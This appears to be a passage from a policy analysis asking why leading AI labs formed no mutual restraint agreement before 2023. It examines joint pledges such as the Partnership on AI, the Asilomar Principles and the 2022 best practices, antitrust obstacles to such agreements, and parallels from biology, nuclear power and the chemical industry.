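No one proposes in these messages that OpenAI and DeepMind limit anything together. This is limited evidence that no one ever proposed it, because the founders of one lab wrote the messages to each other. If Altman or Musk ever made Hassabis such an offer, it would more likely be in their correspondence with him.

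### What they remembered in court

The trial took place in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI and "there was no counterbalance", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Altman testified that the founders had felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Brockman recalled a dinner at which Musk asked whether Hassabis was evil.

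All three men were describing events from years earlier, and each had an interest in making his motives look good. Their accounts are most believable where the emails support them. Altman's May 2015 message confirms that fear of Google was there from the start, and the 2017 warning confirms that the founders worried about giving one person control.

The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk knew about the plans for a for-profit company and sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Jurors could accept that argument without deciding what the founders had intended in 2015, so the verdict does not settle that question.

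Mallaby's book also relies heavily on recollection. It draws on hundreds of hours of interviews with Hassabis and his inner circle, as well as with critics and rivals, according to Intelligence Squared, which hosted an event with Mallaby and Hassabis. This makes the book a good guide to how Hassabis now explains his decisions, but his explanations of choices he made years ago deserve the same caution as testimony.

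### Four questions for each public statement

| Statement | Action | Trigger | Does it depend on others? | Could anyone tell if it was broken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, March 2015 | Governments oversee and regulate developers | Oversight immediately, stricter rules past "a certain checkpoint" | Yes, on governments | He promised nothing himself |
| Hassabis, January 2017 | Leading developers agree on safety procedures and perhaps a long verification period | Not specified | Yes | No, since nobody had agreed to anything |
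| Musk, July 2017 | Regulators make every company pause | Regulators decide | Yes | He promised nothing himself |
| Brockman, June 2018 | Companies, and perhaps governments, come together "under one roof" | Some time before AGI | Yes | Perhaps, if a lab built AGI alone |
| Hassabis, March 2022 | Developers perhaps pause work on performance | A "grey zone" near AGI | Not specified | Hardly, without knowing where the zone begins |

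Most of the leaders put off the sacrifices until AI was much more advanced. This is true of Altman's checkpoint, Brockman's single roof and Hassabis's grey zone, and of the private plans to become less open and to join a government project. Nobody defined that point precisely. But Altman wanted regulators to start watching companies before then, and Brockman wanted governments to start measuring progress.

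Labs had legitimate reasons to wait before slowing down. Altman thought in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably decades away, and a pause then would have set a lab back considerably while making the world very little safer. Researchers would also learn more later, when they could study systems that resembled the dangerous one.

However, waiting moves the decision to the point where a lab has the most to gain by breaking its word and the least to fear from retaliation. The danger may also be clearer by then, which would make mutual restraint more attractive. Late restraint is easier than early restraint only if the fear of a catastrophe grows faster than the value of winning.

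Planning to slow down only near the end can also encourage labs to race until then. At Asilomar, Nick Bostrom said that the speed of AI progress was very hard to change, and that it might be easier to make sure whoever got there first had enough of a lead to slow down for a few months. Suppose two labs each intend to pause for six months near AGI, and neither trusts the other to join in. Each then needs a lead of at least six months, which gives it a reason to hurry now. They can't both get that lead, and they may arrive close together, without time for either to pause.

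Altman, Musk and Hassabis all talked about slowing somebody down, and only Brockman kept mainly to joining forces, so these statements don't really support the idea that leaders found it easier to talk about collaboration than about slowing down. The five statements also aren't a fair sample of what lab leaders thought, because those who never considered the problem had no reason to speak about it.

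Leaders said much less often that their *own* labs would slow down. The closest example in the table is Hassabis's "Potentially." In practice, labs found it easier to collaborate. Brockman told Congress that OpenAI and DeepMind had worked together on systems that learn from the preferences of human trainers. That research didn't require either lab to delay anything.

None of the leaders made a conditional pledge that named a rival and a particular precaution. A leader risks almost nothing by making a statement as vague as theirs, partly because nobody can show that he has broken it. Hassabis, for example, could keep releasing systems and say that the grey zone had not yet begun.

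In June 2026, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he was still worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs, much as he had been at Asilomar. That September, he endorsed Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development, writing that the direction was right but "the details need working through".

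## What the labs did sign before 2023, and whether it was restraint

No lab leader publicly offered to hold back if a particular rival did, but companies and their staff signed several joint promises between 2016 and 2022. Anyone who thinks the labs had an agreement to hold back would probably cite one of these. Whether any of them qualifies depends on what such an agreement has to contain.

### A test for a restraint agreement

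A promise has to meet five conditions:

1. At least two competing developers make it.
2. It limits what each of them may do, at some cost.
3. Each accepts the limit because the others accept it.
4. The others, or a third party, can check whether each keeps to it.
5. A developer that breaks it suffers for doing so.

The first three conditions define a restraint agreement, and the last two determine whether anyone could rely on it. The consequence for a breach can be mild. In a stag hunt, it may be enough that the other labs are then free to race, as long as they find out about the breach in time.

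Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind had agreed in 2019 that neither would train a language model above a certain size for a year. An auditor would check both companies' computing records, and either company could withdraw if the other went over the limit. This agreement would have met all five conditions. A promise just to study safety together would have met only the first.

### The Partnership on AI

On 28 September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, and Google with its subsidiary DeepMind announced a non-profit called the Partnership on AI. Its members would do research, recommend best practices and publish their work under an open licence, according to the press release in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016). In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* (2016), DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wrote of a forum for talking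 openly about the benefits and challenges of AI, and of breaking down barriers between the companies' research teams.

The founders contributed their researchers' time and, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, an undisclosed sum of money over several years. They also gave half the seats on the board to people from outside the companies. But a member could pay its share and attend every meeting while competing as hard as before. The Partnership also didn't intend to lobby governments, so it wasn't going to ask them for a rule that would bind everyone.

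It also adopted eight tenets, according to McGill University's *Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM join forces to set guidelines* (2016). In one, the members said they would strive for a culture of cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers. This tenet is close in spirit to mutual assurance, but it doesn't require companies to take any specific precaution.

Few large companies stayed out for long. Apple joined in January 2017, and by 2019 there were more than 100 partners, according to History of Information's *The Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society is Founded*. OpenAI was not a founder, though Dario Amodei, who then worked there, took one of the outside seats on the board. The main gap was among Chinese companies. Baidu joined in 2018 but left in 2020. The digital rights group Access Now also resigned that October, saying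 it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes. Access Now had its own campaigning aims, but it had seen the Partnership's work as a member.

### The Asilomar Principles

The conference at which Hassabis proposed a long verification period also produced 23 principles. The fifth, titled "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." This comes closer than any other joint statement from before 2023 to describing cooperation in a stag hunt.

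The way the organisers drafted the list helps explain why it demands so little. They collected suggestions, rewrote them in small groups, surveyed everyone present and kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). A principle that obliged one lab to delay a product would have had trouble reaching 90% when the participants included that lab's own researchers. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) does not define corner-cutting, set a safety standard, or name anyone to settle disputes about either.

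*FLI August, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) reported that research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI had endorsed the principles. The signatories included Hassabis, Musk and Google's Jeff Dean. However, they signed as individuals, which didn't commit their employers. Dean, for example, could sincerely favour cooperation on safety even if Google did nothing about it.

In the Future of Life Institute article *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), the computer scientist Susan Craw said that the race-avoidance principle would be hard to enforce unless people accept it. The psychologist Joshua Greene argued that the only reason to race at the expense of safety is a belief that one will get a disproportionate share of the benefits. If he is right, a lab's signature is informative only if we know whether the lab holds that belief, and the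 labs with the most to gain from winning are the most likely to hold it. Conn ended by asking how teams could monitor one another's safety work without revealing trade secrets, but did not offer an answer.

In August 2018 the California legislature unanimously endorsed the principles. Kevin Kiley, the assemblyman who led the effort, said the endorsement would help reinforce "California's competitive edge". Evidently a politician could support both avoiding a race and getting ahead, because nothing in the principles forced a choice between them.

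The name Asilomar invites a comparison with biology, which Blue and Hogan, in *Getting democracy wrong*, use to criticise the principles. In 1974, a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers generally complied until a conference at Asilomar the following February worked out safety rules. They gave up particular experiments for a known period, on the understanding that their competitors would too. The AI researchers who met at the same place 42 years later gave up nothing in particular. (Most of the biologists were academics, who had less money at stake.)

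### The pledge against autonomous weapons

DeepMind made a much more definite promise in July 2018, when it signed the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018). Signatories promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of weapons that choose and kill people without a human decision. The pledge does not cover drones under human control, or systems that only defend against other weapons (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). More than 160 companies and organisations had signed by then, along with 2,400 individuals, including Hassabis and Musk.

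This is a limit on what a company may do, so it meets a condition that the Partnership and the Asilomar Principles fail. But it restricts a use of AI, not how fast a lab develops it. It also required little change from DeepMind in 2018. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* quotes Hassabis as saying that the terms of Google's 2014 purchase of the company already ruled out military use of its technology.

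The promise is also unconditional. The signatories wrote that laws against such weapons did not yet exist and that they would hold themselves to a high standard in the meantime. They feared that a single group could set off an arms race, yet no one's promise lapses if a competitor starts building the weapons. This suits people who think the weapons are wrong whatever others do, which makes the game closer to Harmony than to a stag hunt.

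The organisations Conn named when the pledge was announced include Google's DeepMind, but not Google itself, Amazon, Microsoft or OpenAI. In 2019 the Dutch peace organisation PAX surveyed fifty technology companies about autonomous weapons and rated 21 of them "high concern". PAX concluded in *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots* that Google and IBM were not building such weapons and that Amazon and Microsoft would not say. The survey was the nearest thing to an outside check, but it was a weak one. The Arms Control Association's *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* explains that some companies declined to answer, and that the analysts had to rely on public documents and on what the rest told them.

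Keeping the pledge became expensive only after 2023. In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. In 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow every lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused, and the government shut it out of a contract and labelled it a supply-chain risk. Google signed a contract which states that the system is not intended for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight", but gives Google no right to veto what the government does, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. A lawyer quoted there thought the wording on weapons had no legal force.

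It is unclear whether DeepMind has broken its promise, and no one is responsible for deciding. Google is the party to the contract, the work is classified, and more than 600 employees pointed out in an open letter that Google's own representatives could not know how the Pentagon used the technology. The only visible consequences have come from staff. Turner resigned over the deal, and the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over the company's military contracts, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Anthropic got roughly the payoff of a lone stag hunter. A joint commitment by the leading labs to refuse the same terms might have protected it, but the 2018 pledge was not such a commitment.

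### Facial recognition in June 2020

In June 2020, three competitors gave up or limited the same business within four days.

| Date | Company | What it announced | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | IBM | It no longer offers general-purpose facial recognition | Indefinitely |
| 10 June | Amazon | Police may not use its Rekognition software | One year |
| 11 June | Microsoft | It will not sell facial recognition to American police departments | Until there is a national law grounded in human rights |

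These were separate announcements, and there is no evidence that the companies discussed them with each other. But firms can coordinate without talking if each holds back because it sees the others holding back, which economists call tacit coordination. If it happened here, the episode would be a small stag hunt in which the players reached the better outcome.

Microsoft had described the market in such terms. In its 2018 call for regulation, which Askell and colleagues discuss, the company's president, Brad Smith, warned of a commercial race to the bottom that would force companies to choose between social responsibility and market success. A company with that worry might well stop selling once it saw Amazon stop.

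Google's restraint on facial recognition was evidently not enough to make Amazon stop selling it to police. Google announced in December 2018 that it would not offer general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through the policy questions. Amazon kept selling to police for another eighteen months, and in May 2019 its shareholders voted down a proposal to stop.

The public mood was what changed in 2020. A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May, and protests against police racism spread across the country. Researchers had already shown that commercial systems made more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. IBM announced its decision in a letter to members of Congress on the day Democrats introduced a police reform bill. Amazon said it hoped a year would give Congress time to pass rules. Neither company gave a competitor's restraint as its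 reason, and nor did Microsoft. (Competition law makes their silence less telling, since rivals have good reason not to say that they are refusing a group of customers together.)

Smith's remarks on 11 June are also hard to reconcile with mutual assurance. He warned that it would not serve the country if all the responsible companies left the market to those unwilling to take a stand. Clearview AI, which specialises in searching billions of internet photographs for faces, did keep selling to police. In a stag hunt, a company that expects its rivals to keep selling has a reason to do the same, but Microsoft held back.

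A third possibility is that IBM's move did influence the others, but not by reassuring them. Suppose police sales are worth 2 to IBM and 4 each to Amazon and Microsoft, and a company that doesn't sell gets 0. Suppose also that whichever of the three still sell share a fixed amount of public criticism equally.

- Before the protests, the criticism costs 3 in total. Each seller bears 1, so all three make a gain by selling. Amazon would gain even as the only seller, with 4 − 3 = 1.
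- The protests raise the total to 9, so each seller bears 3. IBM now gets 2 − 3 = −1 and stops. Amazon and Microsoft would still get 1 each if IBM stayed.
- Once IBM has gone, the other two bear 4.5 each and get −0.5. They stop as well.

The numbers are invented, but they reproduce the order of events and the short intervals. They also account for why Google's example had no effect in 2018, when there was too little criticism for it to matter who else was selling. In this version, Amazon responds to IBM's exit but would have preferred IBM to keep selling and share the blame, whereas a stag hunter is always glad when his partner stays at his post.

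Shared public pressure therefore seems the best explanation, and IBM's announcement may have added to it. Knowing when Amazon and Microsoft made their decisions could help settle this, because if either decided before 8 June, it was not following IBM.

The sacrifice was modest. Facial recognition reportedly brought IBM little revenue, and Microsoft said it was not selling the technology to American police departments anyway. Amazon gave up more because it had police customers, such as a sheriff's office in Oregon. Outsiders could check some of this, since police contracts are often public records. The American Civil Liberties Union had used records requests to expose Amazon's police business in 2018.

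Congress never passed the national law that Amazon and Microsoft had asked for, but in 2021 Amazon extended its moratorium until further notice. In 2023 journalists reported that IBM had signed a contract with the British government for a system that would include matching photographs of faces. IBM replied that the system was not mass surveillance and was consistent with its promise. As with DeepMind, nobody had the authority to decide whether IBM was right.

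### The best practices of June 2022

The last case involves developers of large language models, the systems at the centre of the later race. On 2 June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs published a joint statement, which appears in full in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). They recommended that developers ban harmful uses such as spam and fraud and enforce the ban. They also recommended testing models thoroughly, documenting known weaknesses, sharing lessons about safety, and treating the people who review model outputs decently.

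All three companies sold access to language models, so they competed directly. Some of the measures would slow a company down. For example, one way to enforce the rules was to approve each customer's application before it went live, which takes staff and may drive impatient customers to a less careful supplier. A company could more easily accept these drawbacks if it had assurance that its competitors would do the same.

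But the statement makes recommendations, and approving applications is only one of the measures that enforcement "may include". The companies based the principles on their experience selling access to models, so they were largely recommending what they already did. None of them promised to delay a model, limit its size or withhold it if it failed a test. They hoped other developers would adopt the principles, but did not make their own conduct depend on whether they did.

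Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied supportive quotations but did not join the statement. Anthropic called the practices an important step and Google affirmed the importance of strategies for reducing harm, but neither said it would follow the practices. Meta neither joined nor supplied a quotation, although it had offered researchers a language model as large as GPT-3 the month before.

Six months later OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March 2023 it stopped reviewing customers' applications before launch, explaining that its automated monitoring had improved. That may have been a good reason, and the change did not breach the statement, which left each company free to choose its methods. But it shows that Cohere and AI21 could not have relied much on OpenAI to keep any particular precaution.

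### Which conditions the labs met

| | Competing developers | Costly limit | Because others accept it | A way to check | Consequence for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Asilomar Principles | Only their staff | No | No | No | No |
| Weapons pledge | In part | Yes, but cheap in 2018 | No | Surveys and press reports | Criticism and resignations |
| Facial recognition | Yes | Yes, mainly for Amazon | No sign of it | Some public records | Criticism |
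| Best practices | Yes | Slight | No | Published rules only | No |

Competitors often appeared together and sometimes accepted limits, but the limits applied to particular customers or uses, never to how fast a lab built more capable systems. No company in the five cases said its restraint depended on another's, and no one appointed an inspector or set a penalty. The groups that kept their copies of GPT-2 private in 2019 may have come closer to mutual restraint than any of the signatories, but they had no agreement.

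### How much the public record can show

All this evidence is public, and rivals who had agreed to slow down might have kept the agreement secret, especially given competition law. The lack of a published agreement is therefore weaker evidence that none existed than the lack of a published treaty between governments would be.

People in a position to know also wrote as if there was no agreement. In 2018 Duettmann and colleagues treated coordination between companies as something still to build, even though lab staff had attended the meeting behind their white paper and one of its writers worked for the Partnership on AI. A year later Askell and Brundage, who both worked at OpenAI, wrote a paper with Hadfield that listed what companies were already doing about AI's risks. It mentioned safety teams, voluntary principles and calls for regulation, but no agreement between labs. An agreement would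 have been a better example than any of these, though they might not have known of a secret one, or been free to mention it.

The emails from the OpenAI lawsuit contain no sign of an agreement either, though there is no comparable collection from DeepMind or Google. When Hassabis refused the 2023 pause, he asked who could monitor such an arrangement. That is also some evidence against an agreement, since he would have been less likely to ask if he already had a working arrangement with his rivals.

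It is therefore very unlikely that several leading labs had a lasting agreement to limit their development. Hundreds of employees would have noticed the delays, many of them later moved to competitors, and some would probably have talked. Smaller arrangements are much harder to rule out. Two executives could have agreed over dinner to delay a release by a few weeks, and kept their word, without leaving any record.

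## Why no restraint agreement formed before 2023

The labs may have thought the danger too distant to act on, or been unable to say what would count as dangerous. They may have doubted each other's promises, answered to owners who wanted products, faced too many rivals, lacked anyone to bring them together, or feared competition law. Or they may never have wanted mutual restraint. Any of these would explain why no agreement formed, so we have to compare their other predictions.

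### A danger that seemed far away

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers, whose combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. When Grace's group repeated the survey in 2022, the date moved only to 2059. A company that expects the danger around 2060 has little reason to delay a translation system in 2018.

Much of what the labs did fits this explanation. They took precautions against harms they could already picture, such as fake news written by GPT-2, and put off larger sacrifices until AGI was near. Among the harms that had already appeared by 2019, Askell and colleagues listed biased decisions about credit and criminal justice, lost privacy, and new kinds of driving accident. None of these harms warrants halting the most advanced research.

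But a distant danger should have made one kind of agreement easier. Decades before AGI, no lab knows whether it will be ahead, so each gives up very little by making a promise that takes effect only when AGI is near. OpenAI's Charter contained such a promise, yet no two labs made one together. By 2022 the heads of DeepMind thought AGI might be only a decade or so away, and there was still no agreement. Distance therefore explains much of why no agreement formed before about 2020, but less of why none formed afterward.

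### No agreed trigger and no way to check

Labs can't agree to pause at a dangerous capability unless they can recognise one. Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the ability to measure a particular system's expected harm was extremely limited. A system has too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, and researchers didn't fully understand how large models reached their decisions. Two labs that had promised to pause for anything dangerous could still have disagreed about whether a particular system was dangerous.

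The lack of definitions was an obstacle before 2023, but removing it did not produce a restraint agreement. Companies wrote definitions fairly quickly once they tried. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied precautions to specified capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own versions by May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below them. Each company chose its own thresholds, and none made its promise depend on a rival's.

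The labs could also have used a cruder trigger, such as the computing power used in training. They would only have needed to agree that larger systems deserved more caution, without knowing which capability was dangerous.

The difficulty of verification explains the lack of limits on training much better than the lack of limits on release. No lab could see into another's data centres, so a limit on training would have been hard to check. But two labs could have promised to wait three months between publishing results from a model and selling access to it, and each could have checked the other by reading its website. No such agreement is known, which suggests that verification was not the main obstacle.

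### Distrust between founders

OpenAI began partly as a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its direction. So by 2021, two of the three labs most concerned about AGI had been founded in part out of dissatisfaction with another of the three.

An early attempt to bring the two camps together seems to have made things worse. After Google bought DeepMind, Hassabis set up a safety council that included Musk, and it first met at SpaceX. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, Musk left the meeting convinced that the council was worthless and that Google's executives would accept no limit on their power. This account comes from Musk's side, but it is consistent with the founders' emails about Google.

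Researchers at different labs got along better than the founders did. In 2016 people from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which became one of the field's best-known papers. The founders' distrust did not prevent technical cooperation that required no sacrifice from their companies.

How much distrust explains the lack of an agreement depends on what OpenAI's founders feared. In their emails, they worried that Google or Hassabis would control AGI, and Google could have tested every system thoroughly without removing that fear. Better assurance could have helped if they had instead feared that Google would promise to be careful and then cheat.

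### Owners and newcomers

OpenAI and DeepMind made no agreement even before investors had much influence, which suggests that investors were not the main obstacle. OpenAI took no investors until 2019 and sold no access to its language models until 2020. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent company forgave a debt of £1.1 billion. Neither lab was under great pressure to sell products in those years.

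Competitive pressure grew after ChatGPT's release. *The New York Times* reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" within weeks of the launch. Ownership also limited what a lab's head could promise. DeepMind spent years asking Google for more legal independence, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that the talks had failed. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could have wanted a pause in 2022 without having the authority to promise one.

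The number of competitors also grew. In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Over the next 26 months, Huawei, Naver, AI21 Labs, Google, DeepMind, Meta, a partnership between Microsoft and Nvidia, and the international research project BigScience all announced language models at least as large. Meta shared its model with researchers, and BigScience let almost anyone download its own.

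In the earlier example of a lab that needs every rival to join, those seven would raise the confidence it needs in each from 67% to 94%. A smaller agreement might have been enough, since size doesn't guarantee quality and some of these groups were never close to the lead, but it had become harder to tell who had to sign.

Neither explanation accounts for the lack of an agreement from 2015 to 2019, when there were few leading labs and investors had less influence over them. Together, the two explanations may show why the labs also failed to reach one later.

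### Conveners without authority

The Future of Life Institute brought the labs together at Asilomar, the Foresight Institute did so at its strategy meeting, and the companies did so themselves in the Partnership on AI. But none of these hosts is known to have presented the companies with a draft restraint agreement, and none could have rewarded a company for signing or penalised one for refusing.

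Governments had more leverage and hardly used it. When the White House invited companies to make safety commitments in July 2023, seven signed. They promised measures including outside testing and information sharing, but no slowdown. A host with more leverage would therefore probably have got more signatures before 2023, but it is much less clear that the companies would have signed anything that required a major sacrifice.

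### Whether the labs wanted restraint

Facebook, one of the leading companies, probably did not want a restraint agreement. Its chief executive and chief AI scientist saw little reason to slow down, and that alone would have prevented any agreement that needed every leading lab to join.

For OpenAI and DeepMind the evidence is more ambiguous. Labs in a stag hunt should want conditional pledges, and labs in a Prisoner's Dilemma should want enforcement. Before 2023, lab leaders called for regulation several times but never publicly offered a rival a specific conditional pledge, which fits the Prisoner's Dilemma somewhat better. But a lab in a stag hunt might also ask for regulation if it thought its rivals would never believe its pledge, or if its lawyers had advised against one.

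### Why a joint delay may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the oldest American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the *rule of reason*, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

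If two labs agree to delay their products, customers are left with older systems for longer, and neither lab faces pressure to match the other. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat such a deal as restricting output or slowing innovation. A statute on joint research protects registered ventures, but only partially, according to the firm.

Concern for safety may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court ruled that nobody may defend a restraint of trade by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.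 They would have a stronger defence if they argued that the agreement improved their products, because a court can weigh that claim.

Judges also have reason to be suspicious when rivals agree to hold back a technology. In 1969 the American government settled a case accusing the large carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Two AI labs might instead be trying to protect the public, but a judge would have to work out from their documents whether they were.

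### What the 2000 guidelines allowed

In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice published guidelines on how they would judge collaborations between competitors. The agencies regarded many as "not only benign but procompetitive", as quoted in Mondaq's *Out with the old in with the statutes and caselaw again*. They also described "safety zones" for collaborations they would not normally challenge. One zone covered partners that together had no more than 20% of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three independent groups outside the collaboration could do comparable work.

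Neither safety zone in the antitrust guidelines protected agreements that courts condemn automatically, and the guidelines listed slower research as a possible harm. OpenAI and DeepMind could probably have worked together on interpreting neural networks under the research zone. A slowdown that included every leading lab would not have qualified, because too few independent groups would have remained outside it. Adding signatories would have reassured the labs more but made the agreement harder to defend under the guidelines.

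The FTC and DOJ withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors on 11 December 2024, so the withdrawal can't explain why no agreement formed before 2023. The agencies said the guidelines failed to account for new technologies such as AI and risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the statutes, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). The FTC voted 3–2, with both Republican commissioners dissenting, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman.

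In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines they had withdrawn, and the FTC invited comments until 24 April. They were still revising the guidelines on 1 July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026) and do not appear to have issued new ones by November. The underlying law has not changed, and the agencies cautioned when they withdrew the guidelines that they would not judge collaborations differently (Morgan Lewis, *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors*, 2024).

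### Hua and Belfield on European law

*AI & Antitrust* (2021), by the competition lawyer Shin-Shin Hua and the policy researcher Haydn Belfield, is the fullest study of the antitrust problem from this period. It examines fourteen proposed forms of cooperation between AI companies, including the Windfall Clause and OpenAI's promise to stop competing. It concentrates on European Union law, which applies to foreign companies that do business in Europe.

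EU law forbids some agreements because of their purpose, so the authorities don't have to prove any effect on the market. Hua and Belfield's examples include limits on output, payments to a competitor to delay a launch, and exchanges of information that reduce uncertainty about what a competitor will do. Two labs in a stag hunt need to reduce that uncertainty because it makes them race. Competition law treats it as valuable because it makes rivals compete harder.

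Labs also can't avoid the law by keeping their agreements informal. The law covers gentlemen's agreements and conditional agreements reached during negotiations, even if the companies never carry them out. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, which would have been about $26 billion for Google's parent company in 2021.

An agreement can qualify for an exemption if it meets four conditions, and the companies have to prove that it does:

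- It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress.
- Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction must be indispensable to achieving it.
- The agreement must not allow the companies to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

Suppose several labs agreed to wait three months before each release so that they could test their systems. To show that the agreement was indispensable, they would have to explain why each couldn't test for three months by itself. They could answer with the stag hunt, since a lab that waits alone loses ground to rivals that don't. But they would also have to show how likely and how large the benefit was, at a time when they couldn't measure the danger. And if every leading lab joined, they would need to convince the authorities that they still competed in other ways.

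Hua and Belfield concluded that companies could avoid serious legal problems by structuring their cooperation carefully. They also warned that legal uncertainty could discourage companies from cooperating even if no investigation followed. Their optimism seems justified for shared safety standards and accident reports. It seems less justified for an agreement simply to slow down, which closely resembles the arrangements they listed as likely violations.

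### Did the law stop anything?

No one has shown that labs drafted a restraint agreement before 2023 and then abandoned it on legal advice. Nor is any lab known to have asked the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. Hua and Belfield wrote in 2021 that researchers had hardly explored the conflict between AI cooperation and competition law. If the law had been blocking live negotiations for several years, more people would probably have studied that conflict by then.

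This evidence is incomplete because a lawyer who tells an executive not to raise a subject with a competitor leaves no public record, and neither does an executive who follows the advice. Antitrust law probably did discourage some private conversations between labs, but there is no sign that it stopped an agreement they were close to making. It may also help explain why lab leaders asked governments for rules, since American law generally protects companies that lobby together for regulation.

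### Biologists, power plants and chemical companies

Other groups of competitors or peers have restrained themselves, with mixed results.

A National Academy of Sciences committee of biologists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford, called for the DNA moratorium of 1974. It covered experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The committee had no proof that either kind was dangerous. No researcher is known to have broken the moratorium, which lasted about seven months. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, made safety rules a condition of its grants.

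The first well-known breach of those rules came in 1977, when researchers in San Francisco were racing a Harvard team to copy the insulin gene, which promised a valuable product. They used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and started again. Berg himself doubted that the moratorium would be easy to repeat. He wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the scientists involved had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many scientists now worked for companies. We also can't tell whether the moratorium prevented any harm, because the experiments turned out to be much less dangerous than people had feared.

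The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had more power over its members. Its inspectors visited each plant and graded it, and its president showed the chief executives one another's grades at a private meeting. An insurer that the electricity companies jointly owned considered the grades when setting premiums. Every company also knew that another serious accident anywhere might shut down the whole industry, which is why the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

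INPO still needed the government. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left in early 1988.

The industry's record improved greatly. In 2010, INPO's president, James Ellis, told the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s, and that the usual number was now zero. Ellis had an interest in crediting INPO, and the regulator tightened its own rules over the same years, so we can't say how much of the improvement was due to INPO.

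Chemical companies are a closer parallel to AI labs because they compete for customers. After a leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the industry created a programme called Responsible Care. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required its members to follow codes on pollution, accidents and transport. The association did not require outside inspections for more than a decade, and it is not known to have expelled any member for ignoring the codes.

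*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that joining raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants. Members could benefit from the programme's good name without doing the work it required. The association later required certification by outside auditors.

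| | Event or fear that started it | Who checked | What a violator risked | Competing for profit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA moratorium | Fear of new germs | Colleagues, later the NIH | Reputation, later grants | Rarely |
| INPO | Three Mile Island | Inspectors from INPO | Higher premiums, pressure from peers, action by the regulator | Hardly |
| Responsible Care before certification | Bhopal | The companies themselves | Very little | Yes |
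| AI labs before 2023 | No comparable accident | Nobody | Criticism | Increasingly |

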